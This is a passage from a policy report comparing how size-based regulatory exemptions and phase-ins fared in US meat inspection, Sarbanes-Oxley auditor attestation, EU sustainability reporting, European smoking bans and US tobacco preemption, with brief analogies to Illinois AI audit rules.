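Even so, Muth and colleagues found that small plants were much more likely to close than large ones after controlling for age, market share and local wages. In a later paper, *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, three of the same economists (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007) found that small red-meat plants were more likely to close during the phase-in than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule may have hastened some closures that would have happened anyway. The phase-in made little difference to closures of small poultry plants at the time.

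Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, surveyed small and very small processors and found higher compliance costs at the very small ones, even after controlling for scale. In interviews for the 2002 study by Muth and colleagues, large plants reported hiring as many as 20 extra quality-control staff, while the smallest typically gave an existing employee, often the owner, about an hour of extra work a day. Many small plants stopped making seasonal or ethnic specialities because each would have needed its own plan.

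The share of broiler chickens carrying salmonella fell from 20% before the rule to 12.8% in 2003, and the share of ground beef samples fell from 7.5% to 1.7%, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003*. The agency cautioned against relying too much on this comparison, because the earlier surveys weighted plants by output and the later tests did not, and because it tested different plants each year. *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (Food Safety News, 2012) describes a Department of Agriculture study which estimated that the rule prevented 190,000 salmonella illnesses from broilers in the late 1990s. Very small plants can't have contributed much to that reduction, because the rule didn't apply to them until January 2000.

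Plant size was a poor guide to how contaminated the meat was, though it did indicate how many people would eat it. Between 1998 and 2003, 24.3% of broilers from very small plants tested positive, compared with 9.9% from large plants. For ground beef the order was reversed, with 1.9% positive at very small plants and 4.4% at large ones. If the agency had stopped after the second stage, its rules would have covered about 98% of production but missed the chicken plants with the worst results.

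### Auditors' checks at small listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's managers to assess each year whether its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, are working. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine those controls and give an opinion, called an attestation. The act had no size threshold, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which set the starting dates, gave more time to companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outside investors hold) below $75 million.

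Larger companies began with fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004. For the small ones, the date kept moving:

| SEC decision | Small companies' first attestation due for fiscal years ending on or after |
|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
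| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |

Much of the delay resulted from what larger companies paid in the first year. The SEC had estimated that section 404 would cost a company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. A 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, put the average at $4.4 million. Its respondents were large, with average revenue of about $5 billion, but small companies could see that the official estimate had been far too low. In 2006 an SEC advisory committee recommended exempting the smallest companies until there was a framework that suited them. Regulators responded in 2007 with a new auditing standard that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls.

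The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, announced the last extension in October 2009 and said there would be no more. By then, Congress was working on the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, and two New Jersey congressmen, Republican Scott Garrett and Democrat John Adler, had the exemption added to it. President Obama signed the act on 21 July 2010, five weeks after the final date. No company below the size threshold had to file an attestation under the SEC's timetable.

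The cheaper half of section 404, which requires managers to assess their company's financial reporting controls, has applied to small companies since December 2007. The phase-in failed only for the requirement that an outside auditor check that assessment.

The exemption has since grown. In 2012 Congress gave newly listed companies with revenue below $1 billion up to five years without attestation. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a float of up to $700 million. It could do this without Congress because the 2010 law defines the exempt companies by the SEC's own filing categories. A future SEC could narrow the exemption the same way, but so far the SEC has only widened it.

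### What the exemption costs and saves

The $75 million line gave economists a natural experiment, because companies just above it had to comply in 2004 and very similar ones just below did not. Peter Iliev used it in a 2010 study. Companies could hold down their float to avoid the rule, so he sorted them by their float from before the rule took effect. He found that Section 404 nearly doubled audit fees for the small companies that had to comply. It also made their reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended, but on balance it lowered their market value.

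Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that companies below the line tried to stay there. Compared with similar firms, they invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and published more bad news, all of which tend to hold the float down. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu later used the clustering of companies below several float thresholds to estimate how much firms would pay to avoid the rules that applied above them. They put the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at about 4% of market value for the median listed company, and concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the long fall in the number of listed companies in America.

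Other evidence favours the attestation. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that exempt companies had corrected past accounts more often than companies whose auditors checked their controls. That comparison does not prove the attestation caused the difference, because small companies have weaker finance departments to begin with. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that some of them lost $719 million in earnings by leaving weak controls unrepaired. They also estimated that investors overvalued those companies by about $935 million because the weaknesses had not been disclosed.

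The cost of an attestation also seems to have fallen a lot. In a 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office found that companies losing the exemption paid a median of about $219,000 more in audit fees that year, an increase of 13%. The companies in Iliev's study paid for the managers' assessment and the attestation together, in the first year that anyone had done either, so the two figures measure somewhat different things. Still, Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010 based on experience from the most expensive years, and small companies remained exempt as costs later fell.

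In May 2026 the SEC proposed going further in the same direction, by requiring auditor attestation only from the largest category of company and raising that category's float threshold from $700 million to $2 billion. The proposal is part of chairman Paul Atkins's campaign to persuade more companies to list (Ho, *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*). A company would also need five years of public reporting before it entered the category. Managers would still have to make their own assessment, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026).

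The SEC estimates that 26.7% of reporting companies would be newly exempt (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). Only 19.2% would remain covered, but they account for 93.5% of the total float (Hunton, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*). Most of investors' money would therefore stay in companies whose controls an auditor has checked. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress had meant the relief for newly listed companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make limited duties the permanent default. The Ewens estimate also weakens the SEC's case, since lower compliance costs would probably bring few companies to the market. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

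### European sustainability reports

A 2014 EU directive, which each member state had to write into its own national law, required listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to publish information about their effects on the environment, their workers and human rights. It covered roughly 11,700 companies, which first reported on the 2017 financial year. In December 2022 the EU replaced it with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which added detailed common standards and an outside check of the reports, and would have covered about 50,000 companies.

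Under the new directive, companies already covered were to report under the new standards for 2024, other large companies for 2025, and small and medium-sized listed companies for 2026, with an option to wait two more years. The threshold for "large" was low. According to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, a company qualified if it met two of three tests, which were a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees.

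Only the first group reported on time. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed the "Omnibus", a package of cuts to sustainability rules. A separate "Stop-the-Clock" directive postponed the two later groups by two years while the cuts were negotiated. It took effect in April 2025 (Mondaq, *Omnibus I Directive published*), after the European Parliament approved it by 531 votes to 69. The cuts passed the Parliament more narrowly in December, by 428 votes to 218. The final directive, published in February 2026, limits the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put most of it into national law (Linklaters, *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU*, 2026).

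The new threshold is higher than the one in the 2014 directive. A listed company with 700 employees had to report for 2017, moved to the stricter standards for 2024, and is no longer covered. But part of the expansion survived, because the 2014 directive did not cover most unlisted companies. For example, the new rule covers a family-owned manufacturer with 5,000 employees and €2 billion in sales, which the old one did not.

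The cut removed about 80% of the companies previously in scope, according to *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Nexio Projects. The Commission gave the same figure for its 2025 proposal, which had a much lower turnover threshold than the final text, so the real share is probably higher. If 80% were right, about 10,000 companies would remain, slightly fewer than in 2014.

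Member states had until July 2024 to write the 2022 directive into national law, and that September the Commission opened proceedings against 17 of them for missing the deadline. Germany, which has more large companies than most member states, still had no such law when the Omnibus was proposed. As part of the same effort to simplify European rules, the Commission also proposed relief for "small mid-cap" companies under the AI Act.

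### Why the meat timetable held

The length of the planned delay does not explain why some phase-ins were completed and others cancelled. The SEC originally gave small companies about ten months more than large ones, the shortest gap of the three. Very small meat plants got two years more than large plants, and they were the ones that ended up covered. A short first delay gives exempt firms little time to organise, but it also gives the regulator little time to make compliance cheaper. The meat agency had model plans and a lighter testing schedule in place before the smallest plants had to comply. The SEC's cheaper auditing standard came in 2007, two years after small companies were first due to comply. By then those companies had won several postponements and had allies in Congress.

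Early results mattered more. Some people had said that small plants could never manage the system, and in 1999 Glickman answered them with results from those plants' first six months. Supermarket News' *HACCP Plan Working at Small Plants* reported him saying that the share of their young chickens with salmonella had fallen from 20% to 13.9%. An agency can publish a salmonella rate six months after a rule takes effect. With attestation, the early news was about cost. Companies had invoices to show Congress, but the frauds that an auditor's check prevents never become visible.

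The meat agency could inspect every plant from the first day, and the SEC could in effect do the same because every small listed company already had an outside auditor. But the government bears most of the cost of a meat inspector, while a company pays its own auditor, and a small company pays far more relative to its size. In Europe, the reporting companies also had to pay for the outside check, and many countries did not yet have a national law requiring them to commission one.

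Large firms' interests also differed. The American Meat Institute, which represents the big packers, had petitioned for a compulsory system, and a packer that has paid for one does not want a cheaper competitor exempted. A large listed company loses nothing when a small company in another industry skips an attestation. In Europe, many of the companies already reporting wanted relief for themselves. This fits the prediction in section 2 that covered firms want other firms covered only where they compete for the same customers.

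Changes of government explain the European case best. Parties on the right gained seats in the June 2024 elections to the European Parliament, and the centre-right group passed its version of the cut in November 2025 with votes from parties further to the right. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the expansion and when it proposed the cut, so the change was in the parliamentary majority she had to work with. The same president and agriculture secretary were in office from the meat rule's final text to its last deadline. But American party politics explains little about attestation. SEC chairs appointed by presidents of both parties postponed it, and the Congress that cancelled it had Democratic majorities in both houses.

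All three cases fit the prediction that a phase-in usually finishes if it keeps its early dates and tends to end in an exemption if it slips. But three cases are few, and the delay may not cause the exemption, since companies strong enough to win a postponement may also be strong enough to win an exemption later without its help. The European votes suggest that delay does have some effect. Many members who would not vote for the cut had been willing to vote for a postponement, which ensured that no second group of companies had reported by the time the cut came to a vote.

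The yearly independent audit that Illinois will require of large AI developers from 2028 is more like attestation than meat inspection. The developer pays a private auditor, and a year without an AI catastrophe will be weak evidence of whether the audit was worth the money. If Illinois later considers extending the audit to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, the clearest evidence will probably be what the first audits cost.

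## Smoking bans that exempted small bars

Small listed companies were exempted from the auditor's check because it would have cost them more, relative to their size, than it cost large ones. A smoking ban doesn't impose a similar compliance cost, since a bar owner can comply by removing the ashtrays. Even so, between 2006 and 2011 at least nine European countries restricted smoking in bars and restaurants but exempted some of them, usually the small ones. By December 2026 Spain, the Netherlands and Austria had ended their exemptions, but most German states had not.

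Most of these laws let large venues set aside a separate room for smokers. The argument for exempting small bars was that a bar with only one room could not do this.

| Place | Rule for small venues | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | From 2006, owners of venues under 100 m² chose | Parliament, from January 2011 |
| Netherlands | From July 2011, cafés under 70 m² without staff were exempt | Supreme Court, October 2014 |
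| Austria | Under a 2008 act, owners of one-room venues under 50 m² chose (80 m² if the law prevented them from dividing the room) | Parliament, from November 2019 |
| Bavaria | From 2009, small pubs could allow smoking | Referendum, July 2010 |
| Most other German states | From 2008, one-room pubs under 75 m² could allow smoking | Still in force |

### Where the exemption came from

The size-based exemption had a backer outside the bar trade, the cigarette company Philip Morris. *The so-called "Spanish model"* (Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández, 2011) draws on internal company documents that American lawsuits had made public. From 1995 Philip Morris paid for a programme to persuade legislators that smokers and non-smokers could share public places. One part, Courtesy of Choice, promoted separate, ventilated rooms. Another, Traditional Hospitality, was for small bars and cafés and involved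 no separation. An international hotel and restaurant association ran the programme in public, while Philip Morris planned and funded it. The programme grew from 460 sites in nine countries in 1995 to 8,357 sites in 47 countries in 1999, when it cost $15 million.

Spain was one of five countries where Philip Morris tried out its Traditional Hospitality programme. Spain's 2005 law then adopted something close to both parts of the programme, with separate areas in large venues and a free choice for small ones. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that the company wrote the policy, and four of the nine European countries with partial bans, including Austria and Germany, had never hosted the programme. Philip Morris had stayed out of Germany to avoid offending the national industry association. The idea also spread by example. In 2007 and 2008, German tobacco lobbyists and the hotel and restaurant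 association cited Spain as a fair solution, and Dutch opponents of a full ban later cited Germany.

The exemption therefore had a defender with far more money than any bar owner, which gained from it without being covered or exempt itself. Companies that sell computing power to small AI developers are in a similar position.

### Spain

Spain's 2005 law required venues larger than 100 square metres to be smoke-free except for a separately ventilated area of less than 30% of the floor. *Impact of the Spanish Smoking Law on Exposure to Second-Hand Smoke* cites an estimate that only 10% to 20% of the smaller venues chose to ban smoking.

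Spain's smoking law significantly reduced nicotine in the air only where it stopped people smoking. *Impact of the Spanish Smoking Law on Exposure to Secondhand Smoke* compared nicotine levels in 398 workplaces, bars and other premises before and after the law took effect. Nicotine fell by 96.7% in bars and restaurants that went smoke-free and by 88.9% in the non-smoking parts of divided ones. It did not change significantly where owners still allowed smoking. Only 103 of the premises were bars, restaurants or nightclubs, but that is enough to detect a difference this large.

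In June 2010 the governing Socialists and smaller left-wing parties introduced a bill to end the exemption, the *Proposición de Ley por la que se modifica la Ley 28/2005* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2010). They argued mainly that the law protected office workers but left bar workers, who could not smoke at work themselves, breathing their customers' smoke. Fernández, in *From partial to comprehensive smoking bans*, credits the change to the measurements of smoke, growing public support, determined health officials, and steady pressure from scientific societies, trade unions and citizens' groups. Every party in parliament backed the reform, which took effect on 2 January 2011.

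Regional governments enforce Spain's smoking ban. Under *Ley 42/2010* (2010), published in the official gazette (BOE), an owner who lets customers smoke faces a fine of €601 to €10,000, while a smoker caught once faces a fine of up to €30. The law also required the health ministry to send parliament two reports on its effects over the next four years.

*Impact of the new smoke-free legislation (law 42/2010)* (2011) measured fine particles, a common marker of tobacco smoke, in bars, restaurants and nightspots. The median indoor level fell from 204 micrograms per cubic metre in 2008 to 19 in 2011. Part of that fall probably had other causes, because the level outside the venues also dropped, from 47 to 19. Indoor levels were more than four times outdoor levels before the ban and equal to them afterwards, which is better evidence of its effect.

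The dispute over revenue was harder to settle. A spokesman for the hospitality federation, which had Philip Morris among its sponsors, warned parliament that restaurants would lose 7% of their revenue and bars 10% to 15%. The federation surveyed its trade in the first two months of the ban and reported losses of more than 14% at both. García-Villar and López-Nicolás (2014), in *Who is afraid of smoking bans?*, used a government survey in which about 21,000 households a year kept a two-week diary of their spending on eating and drinking out. They estimated how likely households were to spend anything in bars, and how much they spent if they did, allowing for income, employment, family type and region. They found no fall that they could attribute to the ban.

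Their method has a weakness, which they acknowledge. The ban began everywhere in Spain on the same day, so they had no region without it to compare, and the country was in a deep recession. Among households that spent anything in bars, average spending fell by about 24% between 2006 and 2012, and it is hard to separate a small effect of the ban from a fall that big. However, in the national accounts, activity in the trade shrank by 4.6% a year before the ban and by 4% a year after it, which would be odd if the ban had cost bars a tenth of their sales. *Economic impact of smoke-free legislation* also found no effect on the number of bars and restaurants. *Impact of new Spanish smoke-free legislation on the business activity of bars* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about spending, but it used the same household survey, so it adds less evidence.

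The law has remained in place since, and the dispute is now about smoking outdoors. The 2010 act treats a covered space with no more than two walls as open air, so customers can smoke on many terraces. In July 2026 the government approved a bill that would ban smoking on terraces and beaches, as Agencia SINC's *El Gobierno da luz verde a endurecer la ley antitabaco* reports. The hospitality industry objects that the bill would hurt tourism, according to Europa Press' *La hostelería rechaza el inicio del trámite parlamentario* (2026). This time the parties have no consensus. According to Redacción Médica's *La ley antitabaco encara una dura negociación marcada por su 'esencia'* (2026), the governing parties defend the bill on scientific grounds, the conservative Partido Popular calls it improvised, and the far-right Vox rejects its new prohibitions.

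### The Netherlands

The Dutch started with a full ban and later narrowed it. From July 2008 nobody could smoke in a bar or restaurant outside a sealed smoking room. The government had justified the ban as protection for workers, so owners who ran a café alone could object that they had no workers to protect. The government suspended the ban for them in 2009. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2010 that the ban did apply to them, but a new coalition took office that autumn under the slogan "freedom and responsibility" and promised an exemption. From July 2011 cafés under 70 square metres with no staff could allow smoking.

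Schneider and colleagues cite news reports that just over 3,000 of some 5,500 bars stood to benefit from the exemption, while health groups quoted in *Dutch groups appeal against “irresponsible” plan to exempt small cafés* feared that as many as 10,000 cafés would. The groups expected these cafés to become places where young people took up smoking.

Widespread disobedience helped bring about the exemption. Toebes and Bantema report in *Tobacco control legislation in the Netherlands* that more than half of bar owners violated the ban within two years, and that their cases attracted a lot of press. Interviews in LSE's *How small bars resist smoking bans in the Netherlands* suggest that disobedience spread through competition between bars. One owner didn't mind the ban but said that would change if nearby bars put their ashtrays back, because customers would leave.

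The health group Clean Air Nederland sued the state, arguing that the exemption violated the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and was unfair to bars that obeyed the law. The group lost in 2012, as DutchNews.nl's *Customers can continue to smoke in small bars, judges rule* (2012) reported, but won on appeal the following year. The Supreme Court upheld the appeal ruling on 10 October 2014, and the exemption ended that day. The group won on the convention argument. Article 8 of the convention requires countries to protect people from smoke in indoor public places, and according to the legal database Tobacco Control Laws, the court found the article precise enough to override a contradictory national law directly.

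The lawsuit probably changed the date of the ban's return by only a few months. The government had announced in February 2013 that it would restore the ban in 2015, and the lower house had already passed the bill when the court ruled. Parliament gave final approval in November 2014. In the papers for that bill (on the state's website, Officiële Bekendmakingen), the government put more weight than before on the health of customers, which gave no grounds for exempting cafés without staff. The ruling mattered more afterwards, because a later coalition could not restore the exemption by decree without breaching the convention. In September 2019 the Supreme Court used the same article to forbid smoking rooms with immediate effect, as the health ministry (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport) told parliament in *Tabaksbeleid* (2019).

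Compliance improved slowly. The Dutch food and product safety authority, which enforces the ban, made 22,862 inspections in 2014 and imposed 1,578 fines, mostly on clubs and bars. Fines were €600 for a first offence and up to €4,500 for repeated ones. DutchNews.nl (2014) reported that 57% of bars and cafés complied that autumn and that the authority planned no extra inspections after the ruling. A few months later, a study of about 900 venues found 74% compliance in bars and clubs and almost 100% in restaurants, according to NL Times' *Many bars, clubs still ignore smoking ban* (2015). The two counts use different categories, so the real improvement may be smaller than 17 points.

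### Austria

Austria's 2008 act followed the usual pattern, allowing smoking rooms in larger venues and letting the smallest choose whether to permit smoking. District authorities enforced it, mostly in response to complaints. In a 2013 study, Manfred Neuberger and colleagues measured particles in Viennese venues and found that smoke drifted into the non-smoking rooms, where the air was worse than in fully smoke-free venues.

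In July 2015 a coalition of Social Democrats and the conservative People's Party passed a full ban. The law gave a tax bonus to owners who went smoke-free early, partly to make up for what they had spent on dividing their premises. But the ban would not start until May 2018, almost three years later, and an election fell in between. The People's Party won it and formed a government with the far-right Freedom Party, whose leader, Heinz-Christian Strache, had campaigned to keep smoking in bars. In March 2018, less than six weeks before the ban was due to start, the new majority cancelled it.

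The Vienna medical association and the Austrian cancer society had already begun a petition called "Don't smoke". Nearly 882,000 people signed, about one in seven voters. Parliament has to debate a petition of that size but doesn't have to act on it, and the government took no action. In May 2019 a secretly filmed video of Strache on Ibiza brought the coalition down. In July, with no coalition to hold together, every party except the Freedom Party voted for a full ban from 1 November 2019.

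The People's Party had voted for the ban in 2015, against it in 2018 and for it in 2019. Over those four years the party changed coalition partners, while the evidence on smoke hardly changed. The petition did not move the government while the coalition lasted, but it probably mattered afterward because it had shown the party that a full ban would be popular. The ban is still in force. Its effect on bar revenue is hard to measure because the pandemic closed every bar in the country four and a half months after the ban began.

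### Germany

German states regulate smoking in pubs, and local public order offices enforce the rules. All 16 states had passed laws by July 2008. Most banned smoking in pubs but allowed it in a separate room. Two pub owners, from Tübingen and Berlin, and a nightclub operator filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

The court ruled on 30 July 2008 that a state may ban smoking in every pub, because protecting health is important enough to justify the losses. But if a state makes exceptions for smokers and publicans, it has to do so consistently. A rule that allows smoking only in larger pubs draws smokers away from one-room corner pubs that live from selling drinks, and so interferes unfairly with their owners' freedom to practise a trade. *Smoke-Free Laws and Direct Democracy Initiatives on Smoking Bans in Germany* explains that the court found nightclubs at a similar disadvantage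 where the law allowed smoking rooms in other venues but not in nightclubs.

A strict law would therefore have been constitutional even though the milder one was not. The court gave the states until the end of 2009 to choose between a ban for all and a fair exemption. In the meantime it let one-room pubs under 75 square metres allow smoking if they served no prepared food, admitted only adults and put up a sign. Most states copied the interim rule into their statutes. In 2012 the court used the same reasoning to widen an exemption again, ruling that Hamburg could not refuse smoking rooms to places that served food while allowing them in places that served only drinks.

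Bavaria went back and forth more than any other state. It began in January 2008 with the strictest law in Germany. That September the Christian Social Union, which had governed alone for more than four decades, lost its majority, and some in the party blamed the ban. The party's new coalition with the liberal FDP allowed smoking in small pubs and side rooms from August 2009. A small ecological party, the ÖDP, then collected about 1.3 million signatures for a referendum, and in July 2010 61% of those who voted chose a full ban. Turnout was 38%, so less than a quarter of the electorate voted for the ban, but no Bavarian government has tried to reverse it. Saarland also has a ban without exceptions, and North Rhine-Westphalia has had one since May 2013.

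Elsewhere, states are tightening their laws piecemeal. Baden-Württemberg's stricter rules took effect in June 2026 but exempt festival tents, and several citizens have challenged the exemption in court, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kein Rauchverbot in Festzelten* (2026). Rhineland-Palatinate's government has announced a wider ban but had not published a bill when the state parliament discussed the ban in November, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wenn es im Landtag um den «Marlboro-Mann» geht* (2026).

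### One complaint with two remedies

The complaint about unequal competition reflects a real problem for individual bars. Suppose a bar with €200,000 in yearly sales would lose 10% of those sales if it banned smoking and the bar next door did not, but nothing if both did. Its owner will allow smoking as long as the neighbour does, and can sincerely say that a ban would cost €20,000 a year. The neighbour is in the same position. This would explain why so few small Spanish venues chose to go smoke-free, and why the losses owners had feared did not appear when all of them had to.

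Poor enforcement has the same effect as an unequal law. In *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars*, one owner saw no financial reason to enforce the ban because the bar next door did not. Another, whose bar was a single room that could not be divided, let customers smoke everywhere.

A legislature can resolve a complaint of unequal treatment either by covering every bar or by exempting more of them. In Germany the complaints came from small owners who wanted to keep their smokers. The court could strike down unequal treatment but could not order a state to adopt a full ban, so an exemption was the natural result unless a state chose otherwise. In the Netherlands the complaint came from a health group, which could also rely on a treaty that recognised only a full ban as the remedy.

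Unequal treatment of bar owners can be fixed by either tightening or loosening the rules, but unequal protection from smoke almost always leads to more protection. The Spanish bill compared bar workers with office workers, and nobody would have proposed to fix that inequality by letting people smoke in offices again. The Dutch government gave up the exemption when it began to talk about everyone in the bar instead of mainly employees.

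The number of exempt firms is a weaker guide to how long an exemption lasts here than in employment law. Section 2 predicted that an exemption lasts longer when more firms hold it and when the duty would cost them more. The exempt cafés may have been a majority of Dutch bars, yet their exemption lasted just over three years. The prediction about cost holds up well, because the duty was cheap. Partial bans had made it look expensive by tying it to a second room, a fixed cost that weighed most on the smallest bars. A full ban needs no second room, so it removed the main argument for exempting small venues. The audits that Illinois will require, by contrast, have a fixed cost that no stricter version of the rule would remove.

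Bavaria loosened its first full ban 19 months after it took effect, and the Netherlands loosened its first after three years. The full bans that have lasted had backing that a new coalition could not easily set aside, such as the referendum in Bavaria, the treaty ruling in the Netherlands, and support from every party in Spain.

American courts give legislatures wide freedom to draw size lines in economic regulation, so an AI developer is unlikely to win an exemption in court the way the German bar owners did. No treaty obliges Illinois to cover small developers. Developers will take complaints about unequal competition to legislators, and their requests will probably depend on the cost of complying. A developer with $600 million in revenue that has paid for an audit may want its $400 million rival to pay for one too. If the audit is expensive enough, the larger developer may instead ask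 legislators to raise the threshold to $700 million.

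## US tobacco control from city ordinances to federal law

American smoking rules began in city councils in the 1970s and later moved up to state legislatures, whereas most European bans came from national parliaments or, in Germany, from states. In 2009, Congress extended regulation to the products themselves by giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco. Size thresholds mattered less than in Europe. The longest-lasting exemption was for a product, menthol cigarettes, and tobacco companies put much of their effort into influencing which level of government would make the rules.

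### City councils go first

Berkeley, California, limited smoking in restaurants in 1977. The next year, a polling firm told the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco companies' trade association, that the nonsmokers' movement was the "most dangerous development" it had yet faced. *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control* (Hobart, Shopland and colleagues, 2000) quotes the poll, which the institute kept secret. Campaigners sought a statewide law by ballot in 1978 and 1980, lost both times to a much better-funded tobacco campaign, and went back to seeking city ordinances. Two official scientific reviews concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke causes disease, and by autumn 1989 local governments had passed 397 ordinances limiting smoking.

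A few of these early rules did have a size threshold. New York City's 1995 law let restaurants with up to 35 seats allow smoking, until a stricter law covered nearly all restaurants and bars in 2003. California's 1994 workplace law exempted some workplaces with five or fewer employees until 2016. Congress set its threshold by flight length, banning smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988, up to six hours in 1990 and on every flight in 2000. Coverage widened in all of these cases, and as with Spain's small bars, obeying the rule required no new spending.

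Cities also filled gaps in state law. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 16 loopholes in California's 1994 law, which found that local governments had closed six on average by 2018. Larger and richer communities closed more, so a worker's protection depended on where the job was.

### Momentum or relief

Local laws could make a statewide law more or less likely. A city that bans smoking in restaurants shows state legislators that the rule works, and its restaurant owners, who fear losing customers to the next town, may want the rule applied statewide. But the people who most wanted the rule may stop lobbying the state once their own city has it.

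The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden called these possibilities a snowball effect and a pressure valve effect. In *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006), they tested for both with data from 1975 to 2000 on all 50 states and the 663 cities and towns of more than 50,000 people. Of the three policies they followed, 40 states adopted limits on smoking in government buildings in those years, 32 adopted limits on smoking in restaurants, and 31 adopted bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. These bans make it harder for children to buy single cigarettes.

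For each state, year and type of law, they recorded whether the state passed its first such law, and dropped the state once it had, leaving 2,256 observations. They estimated how the odds of adoption changed with the share of the state's population already living under a local law, controlling for factors including neighbouring states' laws, lobbying, tobacco farming and the state government's ideology.

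On average, local laws made no detectable difference. Shipan and Volden suspected that the two effects were cancelling out, so they let the effect vary with the professionalism of the legislature, an index of its pay, staff and time in session. The effect of local coverage on the log-odds of a state law became

−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism,

which is zero at a score of 4.54/14.03, or about 0.32. With 90% confidence, local laws made a state law less likely in states that scored below 0.20 and more likely in those above 0.52. The pressure valve effect was the stronger one in just over half the states, about a third were near balance, and the snowball effect prevailed in the rest.

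Shipan and Volden's estimates for restaurants use legislators' salaries instead of the index. Where legislators had no salary, the yearly chance of a state law fell from 4% with no local coverage to almost nothing once local laws covered half the population. At a salary of $35,000 it stayed around 2.5%, and at $70,000 it rose from under 2% to more than 16%. If those last rates held for ten years, the chance of a state law would be about 18% without local laws (1 − 0.98^10) and 83% with half the population covered (1 − 0.84^10). Their explanation is that full-time legislators have the staff to study what cities have done and the ambition to claim it as their own, while part-time legislators treat the problem as solved.

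Shipan and Volden also expected strong health groups to turn local laws into state ones. They measured the groups' strength with a survey of the most influential lobbies in each state. Each extra percentage point of local coverage cut the odds of a state law by over 3% where health groups ranked outside the top 20, and raised them by just over 2% where health groups ranked in the top ten. This result is weaker than the one about legislatures. When Shipan and Volden analysed each type of law separately, the effect of health groups was statistically significant only for the pack rule. They suggest that opponents had a harder time when the debate was about children rather than smokers' rights.

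Shipan and Volden's measure of success is also generous. They counted any restaurant rule as a state law, from a nonsmoking section to a complete ban, so a weak law that the industry wanted could count as evidence that city laws led to state ones. Some of these state laws barred cities from going further. Shipan and Volden left the role of such laws for later work because too few states had them to analyze separately, though their results held when they excluded states that had already passed one.

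Pressure also came from other governments. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a law raised the odds of adoption by 59%. A 1992 federal law, the Synar Amendment, threatened to withhold some health grants from states that did not stop sales to minors, and the odds of a state adopting the pack rule roughly tripled afterwards.

Discussion in Congress alone can have the opposite effect. In a 2015 follow-up, the same two political scientists and Pamela McCann found that national debate made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to act, perhaps because they hoped Congress would act for them (summarised in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*).

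### The industry's answer

The tobacco industry did poorly in local politics. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995, "We could never win at the local level." The quotation appears in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, a collection by the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, drawing on company documents. Another industry spokesman complained in 1990 of having to watch 95,000 local governments. In a 1994 document, a Philip Morris executive compared anti-smoking campaigners to Pac-Man, swallowing one community at a time, and named statewide preemption as the solution.

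A preemptive state law bars cities from passing rules stricter than the state's. It usually came with a mild statewide rule, such as a requirement for nonsmoking sections, so legislators could vote for it as a health measure. Such a law could extend coverage to towns that had no rule while limiting how strict local rules could be across the state. Some bills in Congress would place a similar limit on state AI laws.

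The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) dates the first preemptive tobacco law to New Jersey in 1982. That law covered only health-care facilities and doctors' offices. By 1996, according to CDC's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999), 31 states had passed preemptive laws on smoking, sales to minors or marketing. About three-quarters of the laws on sales to minors took effect between July 1993 and July 1996, just after the Synar Amendment had forced states to legislate on such sales. The timing suggests that lobbyists added preemption to bills that states had to pass anyway.

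Tobacco companies rarely opposed smoking limits under their own names. Hobart and colleagues describe a 1982 study for the Tobacco Institute, which found that open industry opposition increased support for the limits. Philip Morris therefore worked through restaurant and grocers' associations and gave more than $7 million to start the National Smokers Alliance, which called itself a grassroots group. In 1996 the alliance took in over $9 million, less than 1% of it from membership dues. Many restaurant owners had real worries about losing trade, which made them useful to the companies.

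### Repealing preemption

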